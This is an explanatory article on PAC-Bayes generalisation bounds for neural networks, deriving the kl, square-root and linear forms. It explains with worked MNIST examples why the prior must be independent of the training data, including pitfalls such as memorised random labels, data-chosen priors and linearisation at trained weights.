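# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for neural networks and the requirement of a data-independent prior

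## What does a PAC-Bayes bound say, and what is its prior?

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the error rate of a randomised predictor on examples outside its training data. It combines the predictor's error on the training data with a penalty for the distance between the distribution from which its parameters are drawn and a reference distribution, the "prior". PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for a guarantee that holds with high probability over the draw of the data and up to a stated error. These bounds are of particular interest for neural networks, which often classify every training example correctly, so their training error alone is a poor guide to performance on new data.

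Shawe-Taylor and Williamson began this line of work with *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997), and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds soon afterwards. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), McAllester wanted to combine the Bayesian freedom to build expectations about a task into a prior with a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data. According to Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) contains the first bound for a general set of predictors, including those with continuous parameters.

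### Risk and the stochastic classifier

A classifier here is determined by its weights w, a list of numbers that may have millions of entries for a neural network. An unknown distribution D generates labelled examples, such as images with the names of what they show, and the training sample S consists of n independent draws from D. The risk R(w) is the classifier's expected error on a fresh draw from D. The empirical risk R̂(w) is the fraction of examples in S that it misclassifies. The bounds below hold for any loss between 0 and 1, but the error rate is the usual case.

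If someone fixes w before looking at S, the two numbers stay close. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, gives

R(w) ≤ R̂(w) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The confidence parameter δ is the accepted chance that S turns out so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. At δ = 0.05 the guarantee holds for at least 95% of the samples that D might have produced, and nobody can tell from S alone whether it belongs to the other 5%.

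Training violates the premise because it selects w for its performance on S. For a finite list of M candidates, the usual remedy is the union bound, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). The inequality then holds for all M candidates at once, including whichever one is selected using S. In Alquier's example, with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best empirical risk of 26%, the limit is 32.2% at 95% confidence. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) allows δ to be divided unequally among a countable list of candidates. Each candidate gets a share P(w), with the shares summing to 1, and ln(1/P(w)) replaces ln M, so candidates with larger shares get tighter limits.

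This scheme fails for real-valued weights, because a continuous distribution gives every individual w probability zero and the penalty becomes infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by using a distribution Q over weights instead of a single w. They apply to a stochastic classifier, also called a Gibbs classifier, which draws a fresh weight vector from Q for each test input and returns the label that vector yields (Seeger, 2002, *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*). It may therefore label the same image differently on two occasions. Its risk R(Q) is the average of R(w) over weights drawn from Q, and its empirical risk R̂(Q) is the same average of R̂(w). For a neural network, even R̂(Q) has no exact formula, so García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*,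 estimated it by sampling 150,000 networks from Q.

### Prior and posterior without Bayes' rule

In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses what we know or assume about the parameters before seeing data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each parameter value. Simeone and Romano (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that the posterior can be trusted only as far as the prior and likelihood match the real source of the data.

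PAC-Bayes theory takes the terms "prior" and "posterior" from Bayesian statistics but keeps little of their meaning. The prior P is a distribution over weights that does not depend on the sample S. The posterior Q can be any distribution over weights and may depend on S in any way. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, explain that P is called a prior because it must be independent of the examples used to compute the empirical risk. Seeger says Q is called a posterior because it may depend on the sample. The theory does not require a likelihood, and P need not represent anyone's beliefs. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, call the prior an "analytical device" that the learning algorithm may or may not use. For a trained network, Q is typically a Gaussian distribution centred on the final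 weights.

A badly chosen prior therefore makes the bound loose but never false. McAllester stressed this as the advantage of PAC-Bayes over purely Bayesian reasoning, where a wrong prior can undermine the conclusion.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q departs from P:

KL(Q‖P) = average over w drawn from Q of ln( q(w) / p(w) ),

where q and p are the densities of the two distributions. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. The divergence is zero only when Q equals P, and it is infinite when Q gives positive probability to a region that P rules out. On a countable list, a Q that puts everything on one candidate w has KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(w)), which is exactly the penalty from the weighted union bound. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a note first circulated in 2004, interprets it as the information gained in specialising from P to Q, information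 that normally comes out of the sample.

### Three forms of the bound

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the form from which most others follow in 2001, and Maurer sharpened it. Take any P that is independent of S, and n of at least 8. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every Q satisfies

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. The small kl on the left is the same divergence applied to two biased coins, one landing heads with probability p and the other with probability q:

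kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

kl(p‖q) is zero at q = p and grows as q rises above p, so an upper bound on kl also gives an upper bound on the risk. To compute the certificate, one sets p to the measured R̂(Q) and raises q until kl(p‖q) reaches the right-hand side. That q has no closed formula, but a numerical routine such as Newton's method finds it easily. Maurer improved the small terms of the older version by replacing ln(2n) with ln(2√n) and n − 1 with n. At n = 10,000, a limit that had a failure probability of 1 in 100 under the older version has one of less than 1 in 10,000 under his.

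The analyst chooses P before drawing the sample S, and with high probability the inequality then holds for all distributions Q simultaneously. Maurer's theorem places "there exists a Q" inside the probability, so the chance of drawing a sample for which at least one Q violates the inequality is at most δ. The analyst may therefore inspect S, train on it, try a thousand different Qs and report the one with the smallest bound, without correcting for the search. If the theorem required Q to be chosen before the sample, it would not apply to trained networks. P must still be independent of S, because the proof relies on it. Rivasplata and colleagues object to the customary "for all Q" wording because it hides how the Q of interest depends on the data. They prefer to write Q_S for the distribution that a given learning method produces from S.

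A more readable form comes from Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)². Substituting it on the left and solving for the risk gives

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / 2n ).

This is the bound McAllester proved in 1999, with better constants. It bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk directly, but it is looser than the kl form when errors are rare. Rivasplata and colleagues note that a refined version of Pinsker's inequality, with (p − q)²/(2q) on the right, gives a tighter bound whenever the risk is below one quarter. If the empirical risk is zero and K is the right-hand side of the kl bound, the kl form gives R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−K), which is at most K. For a fixed KL, this limit shrinks roughly like 1/n, while the square-root form shrinks only like 1/√n. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly are close to this case, provided the noise in Q does not spoil the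 fit.

The linear form goes back to Olivier Catoni, who developed it and many relatives in the monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). In the version that Alquier proves, one fixes a number λ > 0 in advance, and then with probability at least 1 − δ every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ.

Here the KL term stands outside any root, which makes the bound easy to average over samples and easy to minimise. The minimising Q is the Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to p(w) e^(−λR̂(w)). Some of the Bayesian connection survives at this point: as Simeone and Romano show, the Gibbs posterior becomes the ordinary Bayesian one when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ equals n. (That loss has no upper limit in general, so the bounds given here do not cover it.)

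The awkward part is λ. Its best value is √( 8n [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] ), and inserting this would return the square-root form without even the 2√n. But that value depends on Q and so on the sample, whereas λ, like P, has to come before the sample. One can fix a grid of K values and apply the union bound, which adds ln K to the penalty. Another way out, described in the thesis *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), starts from the kl bound and derives a strengthened version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ at once, at the cost of a small logarithmic term. Dziugaite and colleagues use a different linear variant, with a number β between 0 and 1 that one also fixes in advance:

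R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q)/β + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / ( 2β(1 − β)n ).

### The divergence between two Gaussians

Putting numbers into any of these forms requires distributions whose KL divergence one can compute, and for networks the common choice is Gaussian. Let P have mean μ_P and variance σ² in each of d weights, and let Q have mean μ_Q and variance s². With independent noise on every weight,

KL(Q‖P) = ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) [ s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ].

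When both distributions have covariance σ²I, the bracket is zero and the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². The number of weights then affects the divergence only through that distance. If σ = 0.1 and the means are 10 apart, the divergence is 100/0.02 = 5,000 nats.

Unequal widths make the KL divergence large in high dimensions. If Q is half as wide as P, the bracket contributes about 0.32 nats per weight, or 318,000 nats for a million weights. Increasing the width σ of both distributions shrinks the distance term, but it also raises the empirical risk of the stochastic classifier, because weights drawn from Q scatter further from the trained values.

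### A worked example, and when a bound is vacuous

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has a training set of n = 60,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, the term ln(2√n/δ) is about 9.2, so the square-root form allows a gap of about 0.009 even when Q is identical to P. The table shows what happens as KL grows. Its last two columns assume a stochastic classifier that errs on 2% of the training examples.

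| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Distance between means if σ = 0.1 | Gap in the square-root form | Square-root limit on risk | kl limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.20 | 22.4% | 13.4% |
| 120,000 | 49 | 1.00 | 102% | 88.2% |

The linear form can be competitive, but only if the guess about KL was good. At the same 2% empirical risk, β = 0.9 gives a limit of 3.2% when KL is 100 nats and 48.5% when it is 5,000. With β = 0.5, the limits are 4.3% and 20.7%.

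In the bottom row the square-root form limits the error rate to 102%, which is true of every classifier, trained or untrained. Such a bound is vacuous: it is no better than what anyone knows without training. For the square-root form this happens once KL reaches about 2n, whatever the empirical risk. Alquier gives an extreme case, a small two-class network with 1,000,100 weights, each either −1 or +1, and 10,000 training images. A uniform prior over all such networks puts the penalty near 693,000 nats, and even with no training errors the limit on the risk is about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not follow from his figures, though the conclusion is the same.)

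The kl form always gives a number between 0 and 1, so a certificate below 100% is not informative by itself, and the fair comparison is with random guessing. Guessing errs 90% of the time among ten equally frequent digits and 50% of the time between two equally frequent classes. The 88.2% in the table is therefore just short of vacuous for digits and vacuous for a two-class task. With no training errors, the kl limit passes 50% at about 41,600 nats and 90% at about 138,000. The same comparison applies to the square-root form. In Alquier's example, a million images would lower the limit to 0.59, which is still worse than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss.

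### The certificate belongs to the stochastic classifier

Training ordinarily produces one weight vector, and that is the network people use. The bound concerns R(Q), an average over networks around it, which does not determine the trained network's own error. A continuous Q gives the trained vector probability zero, so replacing that single network with a classifier that is always wrong would not change R(Q). Narrowing Q around the trained weights does not solve this, because with P held fixed, the term ln(σ²/s²) grows without limit as s falls. Once Q is narrow, each further halving of s adds about 0.69 nats per weight to the KL divergence.

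Some results cover more than the average risk over Q. Alquier states a bound for one weight vector drawn from Q, in which ln( q(w)/p(w) ) at the drawn vector replaces the KL divergence and the failure probability covers the draws of both w and S. This bound applies to a randomly perturbed copy of the network, but still not to the network at the centre of Q. Another bound applies to majority votes. If a vote over Q picks the wrong one of two classes, at least half of the weight vectors under Q are wrong on that input, so the vote's risk is at most 2R(Q). The factor of 2 makes this guarantee weaker, even though one would expect the vote to be the better classifier. In 2003, McAllester listed a superior guarantee for averaged models as an open problem.

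In practice, the trained network and its noisy copies may have nearly equal error rates, particularly when small changes to the weights barely alter the outputs. One can check this on held-out examples, but that evidence about the network does not come from the PAC-Bayes theorem.

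## Why must the prior be independent of the data, and why can trained weights not supply it?

Only one step in the proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound requires the prior P to be independent of the sample S. That step swaps the order of averaging over samples and averaging over weights. The algebra before it holds for any P, including one centred on the trained weights. The proof below follows Maurer, slightly reordered to keep the swap separate.

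For a weight vector w, define

g(w, S) = e^( n · kl( R̂(w) ‖ R(w) ) ).

g is 1 when the error rate on S equals the true risk. It increases as the gap between them widens, and for a fixed gap it grows exponentially in n. A large g therefore means that S is misleading about the true risk of w. Below, E_S is the average over samples of n independent draws from D, and E_P is the average over weights drawn from P.

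### Change of measure

The first step passes from Q to P. For any function f of the weights,

average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ e^f ].

Alquier traces this inequality to Kullback for finite sets of predictors and to Donsker and Varadhan for the general case. The derivation starts by multiplying and dividing by the density q, which turns the average of e^f under P into an average of e^(f − ln(q/p)) under Q. (If Q rules out a region that P allows, the new average is smaller, but the inequality still holds.) Because the exponential is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that its average is at least the exponential of the average exponent. The average exponent is the average of f under Q minus KL(Q‖P), and taking logarithms gives the result.

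Now let f be ln g, that is, n · kl( R̂(w) ‖ R(w) ). Because kl is convex too, n · kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) is at most the average of f under Q. Together these give

n · kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z(S), where Z(S) = E_P[ g(w, S) ].

This statement does not involve probability yet; it holds for each sample separately. Z(S) depends on P but not on Q, so any limit on Z(S) applies to every Q at once, and the analyst can search over Q without adding a penalty for the search.

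### Exchanging the two averages

Nobody can compute Z(S), because it contains the unknown risks R(w). One can still limit its average over samples by changing the order of averaging:

E_S[ E_P[ g(w, S) ] ] = E_P[ E_S[ g(w, S) ] ].

On the left, we draw a sample and then average over weights. On the right, we hold the weights fixed and average over all the samples that D might produce. Exchanging the order is the step that needs a data-independent prior, because Fubini's theorem justifies it when P is the same distribution for every S. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) makes this assumption explicit when it restates the general PAC-Bayes inequality for a different statistical problem. In that version, the data and the predictor are independent random variables under the prior, and the proof ends by applying Fubini's theorem.

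Suppose instead that the prior depends on the sample, and write it P_S. The average on the left is still defined, and we can still reverse the order of averaging, but the inner average then runs over the samples that are likely given that P_S produced w. If P_S is concentrated on the trained weights, those are the samples that w fits well. They no longer behave like n independent draws from D, which the next step requires.

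### The moment of a fixed network

Fix w before drawing the sample, and let r be its risk. The number of errors k on S then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability r. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k examples out of n, the inner average is

E_S[ g(w, S) ] = Σ C(n, k) r^k (1 − r)^(n−k) · e^( n · kl(k/n ‖ r) ) = Σ C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k),

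where k runs from 0 to n. The risk r has cancelled. A fixed network with 1% risk and a fixed network with 90% risk have the same moment, and it depends only on n. (At a risk of exactly 0 or 1 the moment is 1.)

A fixed network w with risk r has an error rate near p on the sample with probability roughly e^(−n · kl(p‖r)). On such samples g is roughly e^(n · kl(p‖r)), so the two factors cancel. Samples that are very misleading about w have a very large g, but they are correspondingly rare.

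The remaining sum has n + 1 terms, most of them of order 1/√n, so it is of order √n. Maurer uses Stirling's formula for factorials to show that the sum is at least √n, and at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. At n = 60,000 the upper bound 2√n is about 490, and his finer estimate is 309. He also shows that a loss taking values between 0 and 1 never has a larger moment than a right-or-wrong loss with the same mean, so the result covers both.

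### Markov's inequality

The average of Z(S) over samples is therefore at most 2√n. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Hence Z(S) ≤ 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and substituting this into the change-of-measure inequality gives

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n for every Q,

which completes the proof.

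Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step. To test the others, he takes a Q with density proportional to p(w) g(w, S), for which the change of measure holds with equality, and concludes that removing the √n would require a quite different proof. Removing it would gain little, since ln √n is only 5.5 nats at n = 60,000. Some earlier bounds avoid the ln n term but multiply KL(Q‖P) by a constant above 1, and Maurer points out that this makes them weaker whenever the divergence grows faster than ln n.

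Rivasplata and colleagues stop the proof before the exchange. Their basic theorem allows a prior P_S that depends on the data in any way, and has ln(ξ/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ), where ξ is the true average of Z(S) over samples. The assumptions of a data-independent prior, bounded losses and independent examples are needed only to show that ξ is small. With a data-dependent prior, the basic theorem still holds, but replacing ξ with 2√n is no longer justified, and the resulting error depends on how far ξ exceeds 2√n.

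### A certificate for a network that memorised random labels

The error can be very large. Suppose each of 60,000 images is given one of ten labels uniformly at random, and a network is trained until it reproduces all of them. Its empirical risk is 0, but its risk is 0.9, as for every other classifier, because a fresh label is a random draw that the image does not help to predict. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) reports that weights sampled to closely fit the training data overfit when the labels are random, but not when they are real.

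Let Q be a Gaussian around the trained weights, narrow enough that networks drawn from it still reproduce every label, and use the same Gaussian as the prior. Then KL(Q‖P) = 0. At δ = 0.05 the right-hand side of the bound is ln(2√n/δ)/n = 9.19/60,000, and inverting kl at an empirical risk of 0 gives

R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−0.000153) ≈ 0.015%.

This would mean at most about 9 errors on 60,000 fresh examples, but the network will make about 54,000. The permitted 5% of unlucky samples can't explain the discrepancy, because the calculation fails on every sample.

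The proof fails at its bound on the moment. Every network drawn from this prior has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 0.9, and kl(0‖0.9) = ln 10, so g(w, S) equals 10^n for every sample. The moment is therefore 10^60,000, but the proof needs it to be below 490. A network fixed in advance matches all the labels with probability 10^(−60,000), and multiplying this by g adds only 1 to the sum over k. Training raises that probability to 1 without changing g.

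With the true moment, the theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues gives a correct bound. The right-hand side becomes ln 10 + ln(1/δ)/n, and the bound on the risk is 90.0005%.

The valid bound also implies a minimum KL divergence. If P is independent of the sample, then with probability at least 95%, any Q with zero empirical risk on these random labels must have KL(Q‖P) of at least 138,146 nats, because a smaller divergence would certify a risk below 90%. That is almost exactly ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for each of the 60,000 labels, the information in a random choice among ten options. Setting P equal to the trained Q makes the divergence zero, so the calculation omits all the information that the weights absorbed from the sample.

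The calculation also fails with real labels. A digit classifier with no training errors and a true risk of 2% would receive the same certificate of 0.015% as the previous network, because n, δ, the empirical risk and the KL divergence are the same for both. The true moment for this classifier is about 10^526, and the certificate understates its true risk by a factor of 130, compared with 5,900 for the previous network.

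### What a prior may depend on

For the proof to hold, the prior can depend only on things that would have been the same, or equally likely, had D produced a different sample.

| Ingredient of the prior | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An architecture fixed before the sample was drawn | Allowed | Same for every sample |
| The random initial weights | Allowed | Come from a random number generator, without the data |
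| The unknown distribution D | Allowed, though nobody can compute it | D is fixed; only the draw from it is random |
| Separate examples | Allowed | Independent of the examples that measure the empirical risk |
| The trained weights | Forbidden without correction | They can encode the whole sample |
| A pruning mask or subspace found by training | Forbidden without correction | Training selected it to suit the sample |
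| A scale tuned after training | Forbidden without correction | It follows the distance that the weights moved |

If the prior P is based on the initial weights, it is strongly related to Q because training starts from those weights. The proof still holds, since it requires P to be independent of the sample S, not of Q. Keeping Q close to P also makes the bound tight. The same random seed can set both the prior and the order in which training visits the examples. But if someone trains from ten seeds and reports the one with the best bound, the sample has influenced the choice of prior, and the result needs a small correction.

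A prior that depends on the data distribution D can be used in a proof without anyone computing it. Dziugaite and Roy describe a result by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor in which Q has density proportional to e^(−τR̂(w)), for a fixed τ, and the prior has density proportional to e^(−τR(w)), with the true risk in place of the empirical one. Lever and colleagues proved an upper limit on the divergence between these distributions that depends only on τ, n and δ. Because the same limit applies to every D, it must hold for random labels as well as real ones. At values of τ that reveal the difference between random and real labels, the resulting generalisation bound is vacuous even for data on which Q generalises well.

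*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains that the prior can be trained on one part of the data set if the empirical risk and n in the bound come only from the rest. The posterior Q may still depend on both parts.

A prior can depend on the data in less obvious ways than by copying the trained weights. Suppose the prior is confined to the straight line from the initial weights, marked 0, to the trained weights, marked 1. Let P be a Gaussian on this line with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is centred on the random initialisation, as the rules allow, and it looks broad. If Q has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. For the network that memorised random labels, the formula then gives a limit of 0.023%, assuming that the network tolerates so small a shift along the line. P does not use the position of the trained weights on the line, but it still depends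 on the data because the line was drawn through those weights. A random subspace drawn before training would have been legitimate.

Tuning the prior's scale after training also makes the prior depend on the data. Dziugaite and colleagues set the prior variance of each weight to its best value for the final posterior Q. They stated that the resulting bound is invalid, and used it only to learn how much of the KL penalty came from a poorly chosen variance.

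### The price of choosing from a menu

Some dependence on the sample is affordable. Suppose that the analyst lists K priors before seeing the data and picks one of them afterwards. Each prior has its own Z(S), with an average of at most 2√n. Whichever prior the analyst picks, its Z(S) is no larger than the sum of all K, and the average of that sum is at most 2√n · K. Markov's inequality then gives

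kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P_j) + ln K + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

for every Q and every prior P_j on the list. This is the union bound inside the PAC-Bayes proof. One can reach the same result without any selection at all, by using the equal mixture of the K priors as a single fixed prior. The density of the mixture is at least 1/K times that of P_j, so the divergence from the mixture exceeds KL(Q‖P_j) by at most ln K. Unequal shares work as they do for single classifiers, with ln(1/share) in place of ln K, and they allow an infinite list if one can number its entries.

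In the memorisation example, the ln K penalty for choosing among K priors is almost exactly right. Suppose that the images are known in advance and only the labels remain to be drawn. An analyst could then prepare one network for each possible labelling and a prior tightly concentrated on each network. After the labels arrive, one of these priors fits them perfectly with a KL divergence of zero. But there are 10^60,000 priors, so ln K is 138,155 nats, and including it raises the bound on the risk from 0.015% to 90.0015%. Since the true risk is 90%, any penalty that is valid in general could be at most about 9 nats smaller. For other sets of priors, the penalty can be larger than necessary. Choosing between two nearly identical priors still adds ln 2, though the choice reveals almost nothing about the sample.

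Choosing the prior from a short list loosens the bound very little. Picking the best of ten random seeds adds 2.3 nats. Dziugaite and colleagues swept a dozen prior scales on MNIST, which adds 2.5 nats if every weight shares the same scale. Even a million options add only 13.8 nats. For a stochastic classifier with 2% training errors and a divergence of 5,000 nats, those 13.8 nats would raise the MNIST certificate of 13.4% by about 0.02 percentage points.

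The price becomes prohibitive when the sample determines a separate choice for every weight. For a network with a million weights, the following menus are all finite:

| Choice made after seeing the sample | Price in nats |
|---|---|
| One of 12 scales, shared by all weights | 2.5 |
| Which 10% of the weights a pruning mask keeps | about 325,000 |
| One of two values for each weight | about 693,000 |
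| One of 12 scales, separately for each weight | about 2.5 million |
| One of 1,000 values for each weight | about 6.9 million |

The pruning mask alone adds far too much divergence for a useful bound from 60,000 examples. Even with no training errors and no other divergence, the bound on the error rate would be 99.6%. As with random labels, the reason is that the choice of mask can carry 325,000 nats, more than twice the information in all 60,000 memorised labels.

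Before rounding, trained weights vary over a continuum, so a union bound over a separate prior for every possible outcome of training has an infinite penalty, as the union bound over single classifiers did. Discretising the choice of prior makes the penalty finite. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) discretises the adjustable parameters of a prior with an ε-net, a finite set of points such that every allowed setting lies within a distance ε of one of them. The union bound covers the points of the net, and a further estimate limits how much the generalisation bound can change between a setting and its nearest point.

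This works there because the prior has far fewer adjustable parameters than the network has weights. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Ten parameters with 1,000 grid values each give a penalty of 69 nats, while a million weights on the same grid give the 6.9 million in the table. Discretising the trained weights therefore makes them valid as a prior, but the bound is vacuous unless some much shorter description identifies the network. Priors for compressible networks are based on this idea.

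### An architecture chosen on the same benchmark

The requirement to choose an architecture before seeing the sample is hard to satisfy on a well-known benchmark. The MNIST digits have been public since 1998, and researchers have compared many networks on them. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, is well regarded partly because it did well on MNIST. Anyone who now places a Gaussian prior on LeNet-5's weights and computes a bound on the MNIST training set is using a prior that was selected partly on the basis of that sample. Dziugaite and colleagues, for instance, took a modified LeNet-5 and a network with two hidden layers of 600 units from earlier papers so that they could compare their bounds with published ones. That is a sensible reason to reuse the architectures, but any earlier selection on MNIST carries over to the new bounds.

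Strictly, the theorem does not cover this case, but the union bound suggests that the effect on the guarantee is probably small. If the community had in effect chosen from a million architectures, the correction would be 13.8 nats. A more generous allowance bases the correction for each architecture on the length of its description in a code fixed in advance. A 1,000-bit description then adds 693 nats, which raises the MNIST limit from 0.015% to about 1.2% for a classifier with no training errors and no other divergence. That correction would matter for a very tight certificate but hardly at all for one of 13%.

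Nobody wrote such a list, or fixed such a code, before the digits were collected, and a list written today can always be made to include the winning architecture. The estimate of a few hundred nats is therefore an argument about plausible size and does not restore the guarantee. A fresh sample, gathered after the architecture was chosen, would restore it. A guarantee from a test set has the same weakness once people have used that test set to decide which designs to keep.

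The usual benchmark choices of learning rate, batch size, optimiser and stopping time need no correction because they affect only Q. The choice of architecture also affects the prior, because it determines which classifier each weight vector represents.

### Linearising a network at its trained weights

The same point exposes an error that is easier to miss, because the prior over weights can be entirely proper. Let f(w, x) be the network's output on an input x, let ŵ be the trained weights, and let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at ŵ. Near ŵ the network behaves approximately like the linear model

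f_lin(w, x) = f(ŵ, x) + J(x)(w − ŵ).

Linear models are attractive here because their PAC-Bayes penalty need not grow with the number of weights. Stack the matrices J(x) for all training inputs into one matrix J, and let λ_1, λ_2, … be the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. They measure how strongly a change of the weights in each of the corresponding directions alters the training outputs. Let P have covariance σ²I, and give Q the covariance (I/σ² + b JᵀJ)^(−1), where b controls how far Q narrows in the sensitive directions. Then

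KL(Q‖P) = ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖²/(2σ²) + ½ Σ [ ln(1 + bσ²λ_i) − bσ²λ_i/(1 + bσ²λ_i) ].

A direction with λ_i = 0 contributes nothing, because the weights can vary along it as widely as under the prior without changing any training output. If 500 directions have bσ²λ_i = 10,000 and all others have zero, the sum contributes about 2,050 nats, whether the network has a hundred thousand weights or a hundred million.

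This calculation is valid for a linear model fixed before the sample is drawn. A network trained on S and then linearised at ŵ does not meet this condition, because J(x) and f(ŵ, x) both come from training on S. A given w therefore stands for a different classifier whenever the sample changes, even if P looks independent of the data because it is centred on zero or on the random initial weights and has a preset width.

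In the proof, the exchange of averages still holds because P does not depend on S, but the moment bound fails. That bound assumes that a fixed w makes independent errors on the n examples, each with probability R(w), whereas here the sample used to evaluate the classifier also helped to build it. If we describe the prior as a distribution over classifiers instead of weight vectors, it does depend on S, and the same fault makes the exchange fail instead of the moment bound.

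For the network with random labels, we can describe the linear model by its displacement v = w − ŵ and fix in advance a narrow Gaussian prior for v, centred on zero. At v = 0 the linear model reproduces the memorising network exactly. If Q equals the prior and the noise is small enough to leave the memorised labels intact, the empirical risk and the KL divergence are both zero, and the formula again gives 0.015% for a classifier that errs 90% of the time. The trained weights have entered through the term f(ŵ, x) instead of through the prior's centre.

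One valid alternative is to linearise at the random initial weights, which do not depend on the data. The training inputs can then be used to set where Q is wide and where it is narrow, since Q may depend on anything. However, the certificate applies only to the linear model, which may classify quite differently from the finished network because an ordinary network's derivatives change during training. Another option is to linearise at weights trained on some of the examples and measure the empirical risk on the rest.

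Ordinary preprocessing can raise the same issue in a mild form. Dziugaite and colleagues standardised every image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, using statistics from the whole training set. Strictly, the classifier defined by a given weight vector then depends slightly on the sample. If the statistics are a mean and a standard deviation for each of three colour channels, rounding each of these six numbers to one of 1,000 preset values would incur a penalty of 41 nats. This adds 0.0008 to the right-hand side of the kl bound when the empirical risk is computed on all 50,000 images. Standardising with preset constants would avoid this penalty.

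## Why is a prior chosen in advance so far from a trained network?

An invented example gives the scale of the problem. A network has a million weights, and training moves them a distance of 20 from their random initial values. The network stays accurate when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.03 disturbs every weight, but not when the noise is much stronger. The sample has n = 60,000 examples. Centre the prior P on the initial weights and the posterior Q on the trained ones, and give both the width σ. Then

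KL(Q‖P) = 20² / (2 × 0.03²) ≈ 222,000 nats.

At δ = 0.05, the square-root form allows a gap of 1.36 between the risk and the empirical risk, so its upper bound on the error rate is at least 136%. The kl form gives an upper bound of 97.5% even with no training errors, which is higher than the 90% error rate of guessing at random among ten digits.

Training moved the million weights a distance of 20, but no single weight moved far. The typical change was 0.02, which is less than the noise on each weight. Each weight adds only 0.22 nats to the divergence, but the total over a million weights is divided by only 60,000 examples. The noise displaces the weights by about 30, further than training did, but in a random direction. Along the direction in which training moved them, the trained weights lie 667 standard deviations from the centre of P.

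### Noise that is small enough for accuracy and large enough for the bound

With the distance fixed at 20, the divergence falls with the square of σ:

| Noise σ on each weight | KL(Q‖P) in nats | kl limit on risk if Q makes no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,000,000 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 222,000 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 28.4% |
| 0.3 | 2,200 | 3.7% |

The last column assumes that the network still has low empirical risk after noise is added to its weights, which is unrealistic in the lower rows. At σ = 0.3, the noise moves the weights by about 300, fifteen times as far as training did, and the network would probably do little better than guessing. Its empirical risk would then dominate the bound.

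Widening P alone helps only a little. If Q keeps its width of 0.03, the best common width for P is about 0.036, which reduces the divergence to 184,000 nats and the kl limit to 95.3%. Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting*, observe that a good Q must be fairly broad and still have a low empirical error, which are the properties of a flat minimum, where weight vectors near the trained network do almost as well.

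Real networks give Q more freedom than the invented one does, because Q can add more noise to weights that barely affect the outputs. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this freedom in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They started from networks trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images, then adjusted the centre and the noise of every weight to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound.

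For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the optimisation ended with a divergence of 5,144 nats, and the wider noise raised the training error from 0.1% to 2.8%. Across six architectures, the divergence ranged from 5,144 to 8,558 nats. For the 600-unit network trained on random labels, the noise raised the training error from 0.7% to 11.2%, and the divergence was still 201,131 nats.

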